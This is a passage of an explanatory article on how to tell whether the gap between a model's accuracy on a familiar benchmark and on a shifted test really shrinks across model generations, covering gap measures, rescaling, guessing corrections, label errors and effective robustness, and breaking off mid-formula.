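# How to tell whether a generalization gap is shrinking across model generations

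## What is a generalization gap, and what does it mean for one to shrink?

A generalization gap is how much worse an AI model does on a new test of a skill than on the test people usually quote for that skill. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and scores on well-known benchmarks have risen with most new releases. When researchers reword the questions, collect new ones or combine familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways, scores usually fall. A common claim about newer models is that this gap has shrunk.

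A generalization gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on a familiar benchmark, the original test, and its accuracy on a shifted test. The shifted test examines the same skill but differs from the original in some chosen way. If *a* is the accuracy on the original test and *b* the accuracy on the shifted test, the gap is *a* − *b*, in percentage points. For example, a child who has learned to multiply might get 18 of 20 problems right when they are laid out as in the textbook (*a* = 90%), and 15 of 20 right when they are word problems that need the same multiplications (*b* = 75%). The gap is 15 points. If the child gets 19 and 17 right a year later, the gap has shrunk to 10 points.

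When the original test resembles the training data, researchers call it in-distribution and the shifted test out-of-distribution. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), which studies training for deductive reasoning and uses harder problems as the shifted test, defines the generalization gap this way, as in-distribution minus out-of-distribution accuracy. Outsiders rarely know what data the largest language models were trained on, so "original" and "shifted" are safer terms.

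### Four kinds of shifted test

A fresh replica is a new test made by the same procedure as an old one, from items no model has seen. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made replicas of two standard image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as the originals, and had crowd workers select them using instructions modeled on the original ones. Every model they tried was less accurate on the replicas, but because a replica is not meant to be harder than the original, its design does not explain the drop.

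A perturbed variant edits the old items in a known way that should not matter. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) pairs 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with altered versions. The alterations change the characters' names in 341 pairs and the number format in 336, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". The correct answer stays the same. The study counts a flip whenever a model solves the original and fails the variant. The flip rate is never smaller than the gap and is usually larger, because a model also solves some variants whose originals it failed, which raises *b*.

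A compositional split tests a model on known parts in new combinations or longer sequences. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) formalize this in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. Each input has several components, each with a fixed list of possible values. The training set includes every value at least once but only some of the combinations, and the test set contains the rest. For example, four positions with two possible letters each give sixteen strings. A tester might show a model ten strings that together include every letter, and hold back the other six. A model that has worked out what each letter does and how the effects combine can answer for those six. Xu and colleagues add that a model pretrained on a huge body of text may already have seen the held-out combinations.

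Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, ran a test of this kind on models that operate web pages. They built pages from three to eight familiar modules, with 100 tasks at each size. Between three modules and eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97% to 46%. If the three-module pages are the original test, the gaps are 66 and 51 percentage points. Some of the fall occurs because a page with more modules offers more chances for error. But if errors on different modules were independent, the three-module scores would imply success rates on eight modules of about 65% for Qwen3-8B and 92% for GPT-4o-mini, so combining more modules seems to lower success well beyond that effect.

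Test problems can also differ from training problems in the length of their worked solutions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) splits its problems this way, with solutions under 595 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text) used for training and longer ones for the shifted test. Models were nearly perfect on held-out problems below the threshold. Above it, a model that wrote out its reasoning as one continuous chain got sharply worse as solutions grew longer, while a model that called itself on subproblems stayed accurate over most of the range.

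A natural shift is a change in the data that comes from changes in the world rather than from a tester's deliberate changes. Researchers assembled CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in the late 2000s, and Recht and colleagues point out that cars and mobile phones have since changed a great deal. Phones in recent photographs therefore look different from the ones a classifier learned from those datasets. Recht and colleagues used images with the old upload dates so that their replica would not add a natural shift.

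Not every test fits neatly into one of these four types. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) has models write programs in esoteric programming languages and compares the results with those in mainstream languages. The esoteric languages are real and unmodified, but they were chosen because they are rare. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of such tests for language models, divides them more finely, with separate types for compositional tests, robustness tests, new tasks, new languages and new domains. Knowing what differs between the two tests matters more than choosing a type, since a model can close its gap on renamed characters and still have one on longer problems.

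### What changes between model generations

A model generation is a release that succeeds an earlier one, as Alibaba's Qwen3 succeeded Qwen2.5. Developers usually change several things between generations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which makes up much of post-training, then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

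Pretraining depends on model size, data and the efficiency of the method, and all three change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so a newer model may be no larger than the one it replaces. Pretraining also improves at an uneven pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 on, predict a fixed sample of the company's code before post-training. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

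Post-training alone can change a model a lot. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. They predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gives a starker example, involving a trait that isn't a skill. It measures how much each of 105 models differs from the others in its choice of answers. DeepSeek's V3-0324 scored 1.61 and its successor V3.2 scored 3.23, although both were built on the same pretrained base.

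Newer models also write out reasoning before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, this began over the same few months as heavier reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. The effects of these three changes are therefore hard to separate in any comparison across that period.

The software around a model, which researchers call a harness, can also affect results by giving the model tools or by splitting a task into pieces and feeding them to it one by one. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) argues that a harness can turn a task unlike anything in training into steps that are each familiar. In the web-page experiment, Li and colleagues let their agents break each page into smaller ones, try out actions there and reuse the attempts that worked. Success on eight-module pages rose from 19% to 61% for Qwen3-8B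 and from 46% to 88% for GPT-4o-mini, with no change to either model's parameters. If an older model is tested without a harness and a newer one with a good harness, *b* will rise for reasons that lie partly outside the model.

Comparing a larger model with a smaller one from the same release can show the effect of adding parameters under one training recipe, but not the effect of another year of development. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which have roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, on the same day in August 2025. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), which compares how the two approve or decline 50 cases, therefore treats them as a comparison of scale and "not a predecessor-successor sequence". The same study also compares Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters with Llama 3.3 at 70 billion. Size and release both change there, so the difference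 between the two models cannot be attributed to either one alone.

The remedy is to compare generations at matched sizes, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does in a study of when models choose to act. The sensitivity score rose from 0.44 to 0.66 between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, but barely changed between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B, going from 0.58 to 0.57. A single figure for the effect of the new generation would have hidden this difference between the small and large models, and so would a comparison of the old 8B model with the new 27B one.

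### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a newer model generalizes better may mean that *b* rose, that *a* − *b* fell, or that *b* is higher than *a* predicts. The first is the easiest to satisfy, since a better model tends to do better on every test of a skill. The second requires two scores for each model. The third also requires other models, because testing it means plotting *b* against *a* for many of them, drawing the line they follow, and seeing whether the newer model lies above it. Researchers call its height above the line effective robustness.

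Two image classifiers from Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 replication study show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. One is a VGG network, a 2014 design, and the other is a Wide ResNet, a 2016 design by a different team. Both were trained on the same images. Across all the CIFAR-10 models in the study, *b* is close to 1.69*a* − 72.7.

| Model | *a* (%) | *b* (%) | *a* − *b* | *b* predicted from *a* | *b* minus prediction |
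|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 84.5 | +0.4 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 89.4 | +0.3 |

From the older design to the newer, *b* rose by 4.8 points and the gap fell by 1.9. Both models lie within half a point of the line, well inside the margin of error of about 1.5 points on *b*. On this line, each extra point of *a* brings 1.69 points of *b*, so a gain of 2.9 points in *a* should by itself shrink the gap by 2.0 points, which accounts for all of the narrowing. The Wide ResNet is the better classifier, and its gap is about the size the line predicts for its value of *a*.

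*b* can also rise while the gap stays the same or widens. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests models on clean and disturbed versions of multi-step science tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 85.3% on the clean tasks and 81.6% on the disturbed ones, while the stronger V4 Pro scores 92.7% and 88.1%. Pro is 6.5 points better on the disturbed tasks, but its gap is wider, at 4.6 points against 3.7. Those two models belong to the same generation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares successive generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, both at 14 billion parameters, on judging whether an answer is acceptable and on listing all the acceptable answers. Neither task is a shifted form of the other, but the gap is calculated the same way. Both scores rose, and the gap between them did not close.

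Researchers disagree about how often models rise above the line. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers under disturbances of varying strength, finds that larger versions of one design lose less accuracy, but that the number of parameters explains nothing further after controlling for *a*. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view for language models in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. Across nine models and six datasets, accuracy accounts for 92.4% of the variation in how consistently a model answers the same question presented in 24 different ways. Consistency is not the same as *b*, since a model can be consistently wrong. BoolQ, a reading test, is also an exception in their data. On it, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differ by one point in accuracy, but the larger model is consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

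### Where a drop comes from

The same gap can have different causes, and Recht and colleagues split it accordingly. They work with error rates, but the split is easier to read in accuracies. Let *A* be the accuracy a model would reach on an endless supply of items like those in the original test, and *B* the accuracy on an endless supply like those in the shifted test. Then

*a* − *b* = (*a* − *A*) + (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *b*)

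The adaptivity part, *a* − *A*, is the amount by which the original score overstates the model's performance. Developers try many settings and keep those that do best on the original test, so their choices suit its particular items. Training on the test items is the extreme case. The distribution part, *A* − *B*, is the systematic difference in how hard the two kinds of item are for the model. The sampling part, *B* − *b*, is the random error from using a finite shifted test.

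Suppose the child who scored 90% on sums and 75% on word problems had already practised some of those sums, and would score 86% on an unlimited number of new sums and 77% on an unlimited number of word problems. Then the 15-point gap consists of 4 points of adaptivity (90 − 86), 9 of distribution (86 − 77) and 2 of bad luck (77 − 75). In practice, nobody observes *A* or *B*, and we can't separate adaptivity from distribution using a single model.

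Comparing many models helps somewhat to separate these causes. Recht and colleagues reasoned that later classifiers had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if adaptivity were the main cause, they should lose more on the replica. They lost less. Chance could explain only about one point either way on a test of 10,000 images, which was too little to matter. That left a difference in distribution between the two tests as the leading explanation, though the researchers acknowledge that if tuning accounts for roughly the same number of lost points in every model, comparing models will not reveal it.

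The split matters when comparing model generations because *a* − *b* can fall without any gain on the new items. If a newer model's developers stop tuning against an old benchmark, *a* falls towards *A* and the gap narrows while *b* stays the same. Only a smaller *A* − *B* means that the shift itself reduces the model's performance less.

Papers use "generalization gap" for different quantities. Recht and colleagues use it only for the sampling part, *B* − *b*, in line with an older usage in machine learning, so their finding that this gap is tiny is compatible with drops of more than ten points in *a* − *b*. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* uses it for how far a model trained on one set of tasks falls short, on another set, of the best reward any model could earn there. That compares two models on one test, whereas *a* − *b* compares one model on two tests. *How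 Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures a "compositionality gap", the share of questions on which a model gets both steps right but the whole wrong. For example, a model may correctly name the country a park is in and that country's capital, but fail when asked directly for the capital of the country the park is in.

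## Does the answer change if the gap is subtracted, divided or rescaled?

The gap *a* − *b* is the difference between two accuracies. Dividing one accuracy by the other, or stretching the percentage scale before subtracting, gives other measures of the same shortfall, and these can differ on whether a newer model has narrowed it. In the formulas below, *a* and *b* are fractions, so 85.6% is 0.856.

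| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | *a* − *b* | How many more questions in every hundred does the model miss on the shifted test? |
| Relative drop | (*a* − *b*) / *a* | What share of its original accuracy does the model lose? |
| Error ratio | (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*) | How many times as many errors does it make? |
| Logit difference | ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] − ln[*b*/(1 − *b*)] | By what factor do the odds of a right answer fall? (The factor is *e* raised to this difference.) |
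| Probit difference | Φ⁻¹(*a*) − Φ⁻¹(*b*) | How much harder is the shifted test for the model, if difficulty follows a bell curve? |

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. The probit of an accuracy, Φ⁻¹, is the point on the horizontal axis of a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Both scales stretch differences near 0% and 100%. An improvement from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while one from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, adds 0.70.

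All five measures amount to converting each accuracy to some scale and then subtracting. The absolute drop uses the accuracies as they are. The relative drop depends only on ln *a* − ln *b*, and the error ratio only on ln(1 − *b*) − ln(1 − *a*). Adding those two differences gives the logit difference. The logarithm of accuracy magnifies differences between low scores, and the logarithm of the error rate magnifies differences between high ones. As accuracies approach 100%, the relative drop therefore often shrinks while the error ratio grows.

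### A worked case from 2019

The image classifiers in the replication study by Recht and colleagues are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to any two models. The researchers built a new CIFAR-10 test set from Tiny Images, the collection of 80 million small pictures that the original came from. They traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search keyword and gathered unused pictures for the 250 most common keywords, in nearly the same proportions. One researcher picked candidates using the original labelling instructions, and a second removed unclear ones. They ran no classifier on the new images while collecting them, so model performance could not influence the selection.

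They ended up with 2,000 images and tested 34 models on both sets. One of the weakest, a "random features" model based on a technique that predates deep networks, scored 85.6% on the old test (95% confidence interval 84.9 to 86.3) and 73.1% on the new one (71.1 to 75.1). The best, a deep network called PyramidNet trained with a method from 2018, scored 98.4% (98.1 to 98.6) and 95.5% (94.5 to 96.4). The ranges in the next table combine the paper's intervals, assuming the errors in the separate scores are independent.

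| Measure | Random features | PyramidNet | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop (points) | 12.5 (10.4 to 14.6) | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.9) | shrinks |
| Relative drop | 14.6% (12.2 to 17.0) | 2.9% (2.0 to 4.0) | shrinks |
| Error ratio | 1.87 (1.7 to 2.0) | 2.81 (2.1 to 3.6) | grows |
| Logit difference | 0.78 (0.66 to 0.90) | 1.06 (0.77 to 1.31) | grows, perhaps by chance |
| Probit difference | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.51) | 0.45 (0.32 to 0.56) | no visible change |

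The absolute drop clearly fell, by 9.6 points (interval about 7 to 12), and the error ratio clearly rose, by a factor of 1.5 (interval about 1.1 to 2). The logit difference rose by 0.28, but the interval for that rise just includes zero. The probit difference could have moved by up to about 0.14 in either direction. The real uncertainty is probably a little smaller than these ranges, because both models took the same two tests.

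The gap can shrink when measured by subtraction and grow when measured by division, and both results can be secure. On 10,000 images, the random features model would make about 1,440 errors if the images were of the old kind and 2,690 if they were of the new kind, while PyramidNet would make 160 and 450. Moving to the new images adds only 290 errors for PyramidNet, against 1,250 for the older model, but it nearly triples PyramidNet's errors and does not quite double the older model's.

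Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which the probit difference would stay constant across classifiers. Each image has a difficulty drawn from a bell curve, each classifier has a single skill level, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. The VGG network and the Wide ResNet compared earlier fit this fairly well, with probit differences of 0.44 and 0.47. The researchers present the model as an illustration and caution against taking it as the true explanation.

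The fitted line has a slope of 1.69 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 (1.07 to 1.19) for ImageNet, so each extra point of *a* shrinks the absolute drop by 0.69 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.11 on ImageNet. Straight lines through raw percentages can't hold over the whole range, though. The CIFAR-10 line predicts that a model scoring 43% on the old test would score 0% on the new one, far below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, where the models' original accuracies run from 21% to 83%, Recht and colleagues got a better fit on the probit scale. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, likewise found much tighter linear fits on probit or logit scales across more than 3,000 trained models.

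The measures disagree on ImageNet as well. Between AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning for images in 2012, and PNASNet, the most accurate model in the ImageNet set, the absolute drop fell from 12.5 points to 10.7 and the relative drop from 22.1% to 12.9%. But the error ratio rose from 1.29 to 1.63, the logit difference from 0.50 to 0.62, and the probit difference from 0.31 to 0.36. Here even the probit difference widened slightly, by a little more than chance would usually produce.

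### Ceilings and floors

The absolute drop is limited because accuracy can't exceed 100% and, on a multiple-choice test, few models score much below chance. On a test with four options, a model that scores 30% can lose only about five points before it reaches chance. If its successor scores 60% on the original test and 40% on the shifted one, the gap has grown to 20 points, largely because the older model's accuracy was too low for a gap that size.

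A gap measured by subtraction can shrink partly because the original test has become too easy. Suppose three generations score 97%, 98% and 98.5% on the original test, and 70%, 80% and 90% on the shifted test. The gap falls from 27 points to 18 and then to 8.5. The gains on the shifted test are real, but scores on the original test were already too close to 100% to rise by a comparable amount.

School testing has the same problem. US schools had to report the percentage of pupils above a "proficient" mark, and people compared groups by subtracting these percentages. Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, criticised this because the gap depends on where the pass mark lies. Suppose that two groups' scores follow bell curves half a standard deviation apart, and that both groups improve by 1.5 standard deviations and then by 1.5 more. Their pass rates might go from 6.7% and 2.3% to 50%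 and 30.9%, and then to 93.3% and 84.1%. The gap in pass rates is 4.4 points, then 19.1, then 9.2, while the gap on the probit scale stays at 0.5.

Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs of Test-Score Distributions*, showed that the two usual ways of measuring the gap between two groups' scores can easily lead to opposite conclusions about small changes over time. One is the difference in pass rates at a given score, and the other is the difference in scores at a given rank. His examples include real data from the US national assessment, and he recommends publishing fuller displays of the scores alongside any gap measure.

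Stretched scales also have trouble at the limits. The logit and probit of 100% are infinite, so a model that gets everything right has no finite gap. A common fix is to add half an answer to both the right and wrong counts. On a 50-question test, a perfect score then has a logit of 4.6, and a single error lowers it to 3.5. That drop is larger than PyramidNet's logit gap between the two CIFAR-10 tests. So a logit or error ratio from a short test is not very informative when scores are near 100%.

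### Correcting for guessing

A relative drop makes sense only if zero means no skill at all. On a multiple-choice test, a model with no skill still scores 25% when there are four options. If *c* is the score from pure guessing, the usual correction is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A model with 55% accuracy on the original test and 40% on the shifted one has a raw relative drop of 27%. The correction lowers these accuracies to 40% and 20%, which raises the relative drop to 50% and the absolute drop from 15 points to 20. The error ratio stays at 1.33 because the correction divides both error rates by the same number.

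Correcting for chance can reverse a trend. Suppose an older model scores 40% on the original test and 32% on the shifted one, and its successor scores 80% and 60%, again with four options. The raw relative drop rises from 20% to 25%, which suggests that the successor is more sensitive to the shift. After correction, the relative drop falls from 53% to 36%.

Two multiple-choice tests with different numbers of options can produce a gap even if a model knows the same share of the answers on both. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest should score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. A model that knows 80% should score 85% and 82%, so the gap halves from 6 points to 3.

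The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among the options. In the 1978 article discussed below, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus describes a visual-search experiment that similarly assumed participants answered correctly if they had scanned the right place and guessed otherwise. Language models often rule out some options or favour certain answer positions, so a corrected score is only an estimate. Questions that require a written answer leave almost no room for lucky guesses and need no correction.

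### Wrong labels and harder questions

A perfect model loses credit on test items whose answer key is wrong. If 1% of the original test and 5% of the shifted test have wrong labels, a perfect model scores 99% and 95%, which gives a gap of 4 points and an error ratio of 5. A model that answers 70% of both tests correctly, and never happens to match a wrong label, would have a gap of only 2.8 points. The part of the gap caused by wrong labels therefore grows as models improve, and can hide a real narrowing.

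Shifted tests built from items that earlier models got wrong are especially likely to contain labeling errors, since many models "fail" an item whose label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines image benchmarks built this way. On one of them, accepting additional correct answers raised the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%, and about half of that model's original errors were on images for which no accepted answer was correct. On ImageNet-Hard, corrected answers moved the effective robustness of 22 image-text models from −3.7 points to +2.1, from below the trend line to above it. The corrections are imperfect, though. On another benchmark, ImageNet-A, the study's judges missed almost all the errors that an annotator found, and scores barely changed.

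Language tests have the same problem. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests how well systems identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses, scoring each system's unchanged answers to 4,861 items against three successive versions of the answer key. Language models gained the most from the corrections, and much of their apparent error came from errors in the key. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrects flawed items in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The corrections raised the scores of eight language models by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items with errors. If a test like this is the original, its bad items lower *a* and make the gap look smaller than it is.

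Whether label errors cancel depends on how the shifted test was made. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that later benchmarks often copy earlier ones, including their wrong labels. A perturbed variant that keeps the old answers inherits the old errors. These lower *a* and *b* by similar amounts, so they mostly cancel in *a* − *b*, but they pull the error ratio towards 1. A fresh replica has its own label errors, which may be more or less frequent than the original's.

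Correctly labelled tests can still differ in difficulty. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photos, all with reviewed labels. The sets differed in how often crowd workers had agreed that a photo showed its class. On the set that best matched the original test's agreement rate, models scored 11.8 points lower on average than on the original test. They scored 3.2 points lower on a set with higher agreement and 2.1 points higher on the set with the clearest photos. The researchers also gave nine graduate students the CIFAR-10 images that models found hardest, 500 from the old test and 115 from the new. The students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images on average. This suggests the new test is harder only for models, though the researchers call the experiment preliminary.

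*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) proposes separating test difficulty from the effect of the shift in language tasks by measuring two drops. The source drop is the ordinary gap. The target drop is the difference between *b* and the score that a model trained on shifted data gets on the same test. For example, if *a* is 90%, *b* is 70% and the model trained on shifted data scores 75%, the source drop is 20 points and the target drop is 5. The other 15 points reflect a harder test. Few outsiders can train a second large model on the right data, so they usually can't measure the target drop for language models.

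### Changes that no rescaling can remove

Psychologists have long known that the conclusion can depend on the scale. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) considered a memory experiment with two learning conditions and two delays. The probability of recall fell more steeply with delay in one condition, so people seemed to forget faster there. But recall probability only reflects something unobserved, such as the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows exactly how the two are related. Loftus drew four plausible curves linking them. Forgetting in that condition was still faster under two of the curves, equally fast under another, and slower under the fourth.

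*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses a driving example to show that equal increases in speed can save unequal amounts of time. On a 100-kilometre trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14.

To say that a gap has shrunk is to say that the drop between two tests is smaller for the newer of two models. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction. If both models do worse on the shifted test and the newer model is better on both tests, there is always a scale that keeps the order of the scores and makes the gap shrink, another that makes it grow, and a third that keeps it the same. In the CIFAR-10 case, the older model's accuracy falls from 85.6% to 73.1% and PyramidNet's from 98.4% to 95.5%. The logarithm of the error rate stretches the top of this range enough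 to make PyramidNet's gap the larger of the two.

Loftus calls such interactions uninterpretable, and Wagenmakers and colleagues call them removable. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. For AI models, the three effects are the difference between the models, the difference between the tests and the change in the gap. In the CIFAR-10 case, the change in the gap is the smallest.

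A crossover, by contrast, remains a crossover on every order-preserving scale. One kind occurs when the newer model is better on one test and worse on the other. If *a* falls and *b* rises, the gap shrinks on any such scale, and if *a* rises and *b* falls, it grows. The other kind occurs when the older model scores lower on the shifted test than on the original and the newer model scores higher on it. The gap then changes sign on every such scale.

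Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results contain a crossover of the first kind. A second version of the Wide ResNet scored 95.0% on the old test and 88.5% on the new one. A DenseNet, a design from a year later, scored 95.5% and 87.6%. The DenseNet did better on the old test but worse on the new one, so its gap is wider by every measure. But the differences between the two networks are within the margin of error on both tests, so their true accuracies may not cross over.

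Wagenmakers and colleagues add a borderline category for cases where one of the differences is zero. For example, if two generations have exactly the same *a* and the newer one has a higher *b*, the gap has shrunk on every scale. But it is hard to show that the two values of *a* are really equal. Two models that score 99% on an easy test may look equal only because the test is too easy to separate them, so Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against relying on conditions that are too easy or too hard.

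Crossovers were rare in one survey of psychology research, which classified only four of 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as impossible to remove. The same study showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, an example of a removable interaction, and only four correctly identified it.

A change that rescaling can remove still matters when the original scale is the one of interest. Someone who uses a model to sort photos cares about the number of misplaced photos, and PyramidNet's advantage is real on that scale. It is harder to conclude from a smaller drop in percentage points that the model depends less on familiar images, because nobody measured that dependence directly.

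### Matching the measure to the claim

The absolute drop is usually the right choice for a claim about practical consequences, because it directly measures the extra failures. It should appear next to *b*, since a poor model can also have a small drop. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second has the larger gap on all five measures in the table but is still one point more accurate on the shifted test.

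The relative drop suits a claim that a model keeps more of its skill when conditions change, as long as the scores have a meaningful zero. Multiple-choice scores need to be corrected for guessing first. Researchers should report the absolute drop alongside the relative drop, because a model with a very low *a* can lose half its accuracy by missing a few more questions.

The error ratio is the natural measure when errors are rare and each one has serious consequences, as in screening medical scans or checking payments. If a user has planned for one failure in a hundred and gets three on shifted data, the ratio of 3 is more informative than the two-point drop in accuracy. The measure requires accurate labels and enough test examples to contain a fair number of errors on both the original and the shifted data.

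Claims that the shift itself has become easier for models should use the logit or probit difference, which allows for the compression of scores near 0% and 100%, though neither scale is the true scale of ability. A change that disappears on the probit scale may come from higher accuracy alone, and fitting a line through many models checks this more directly. Both scales, like the other three, take the accuracies as given, so they cannot correct for a scoring rule such as exact match, which gives no credit for a partly right answer.

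To say that a gap has shrunk without naming a scale, a report needs either a crossover larger than the margin of error or agreement among all five measures. Agreement is weaker evidence, because another scale could still reverse the result, but it shows that the conclusion does not depend on which of the usual measures is used. When the measures disagree, an accurate claim has to name the scale. For example, between the random features model and PyramidNet, the gap shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio of errors. Printing all four accuracies, the number of questions in each test and the chance score lets readers check the other measures.

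## Is the newer model more robust, or only more accurate?

As the first section's two CIFAR-10 classifiers showed, both a rise in *b* and a smaller gap can come from higher accuracy alone. Take the last section's two models, which fell from 80% to 75% and from 90% to 76%. Neither their gaps nor their shifted scores show whether the second copes with the shift better than a 90% model normally would. The pair is an invented example from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, in which Taori, Dave and colleagues propose comparing each model with others of the same original accuracy. They define

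effective robustness = *b* − β(*a*)

where β(*a*) is the accuracy that ordinary models with an original accuracy of *a* reach on the shifted test. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the original test get 72% on the shifted one, and ordinary models that score 90% get 80%. Then the first model has an effective robustness of +3 points and the second −4. With different ordinary models the verdict could change, so most of the work lies in finding β.

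### Fitting the line

The baseline should contain only models without the feature being tested. Taori and colleagues collected 204 ImageNet classifiers but fitted their line to only 78, all trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any technique meant to improve robustness. Including the models trained for robustness would have raised the line and hidden part of the gain they were looking for. The baseline also needs to cover a wide range of accuracy, so Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) added several low-accuracy models to theirs in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*.

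The next step is to convert both accuracies to the logit or probit scale and fit a straight line through the baseline models. On the logit scale,

logit β(*a*) = *w* · logit(*a*) + *c*

and converting back to percentages gives the prediction for any *a*. If *w* is 1, the shift lowers every model's odds of a right answer by the same factor. Comparing two models by their logit differences, as in the last section, quietly assumes this. Fitting *w* lets the data decide how the cost of the shift changes with accuracy.

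Each model's effective robustness also needs an error band. Part of the error comes from the limited number of test items. On ImageNetV2, the replica of ImageNet that Recht and colleagues built, a model that scores 80% on the 10,000 images has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The position of the line is uncertain too. Taori and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by refitting the line 1,000 times on random resamples of the baseline models. Ordinary models also scatter around the line. On ImageNetV2, GoogLeNet lies 1.0 point above it and a wide version of ResNet-101 lies 0.9 below, so a one-point advantage is not unusual.

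### What the early studies found

Taori and colleagues fitted lines for four natural shifts. R², the share of the variation in shifted scores that a line explains, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on two other tests, and 0.83 on a set of video frames whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not lift models above these lines. Training on much more data sometimes did, but only slightly. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes of image was 2.1 points above the line, and EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images, was 1.1 above it. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images was 0.2 below.

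In the last section's comparison, the absolute drop on ImageNetV2 shrank by 1.8 points from AlexNet to PNASNet. Their figures put effective robustness at −0.3 for AlexNet and +0.2 for PNASNet, so the line predicts about 1.3 points of the narrowing from PNASNet's higher accuracy. The other half-point is within the scatter around the line.

A model can gain effective robustness even as its accuracy falls. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a model, were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test of similar video frames. But ResNet-50 models trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than ordinary ResNet-50s, because they had lost so much accuracy overall. The study therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in *b* from the original model to the modified one.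 For two generations, this is the newer model's *b* minus the older one's. A claim of real progress needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

Miller and colleagues extended the method to satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data, and called the pattern "accuracy on the line". Across 219 ImageNet models, the line through accuracies on the original test and the replica has an R² of 0.996. Across 162 classifiers of satellite images, tested on later years and on their worst-performing region, the R² is 0.984. The researchers also found that changing only a network's size, how long it trained, or how much of the CIFAR-10 training set it used (from 1% to 80%) moved it along the same line. If a newer image classifier differs from its predecessor only in these ways, its *b* should rise by about as much as the line predicts.

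### Why models might fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the pattern. Images of two classes form two round clouds in a space of *d* dimensions, centred at μ and −μ and with spread σ. A linear classifier sorts images by their position along some direction θ, taken here to have length 1. Its accuracy on the original data satisfies

Φ⁻¹(*a*) = θ·μ / σ

The shift then multiplies the centres by a factor α, multiplies the spread by γ, and pushes the centres a distance *s* in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy satisfies

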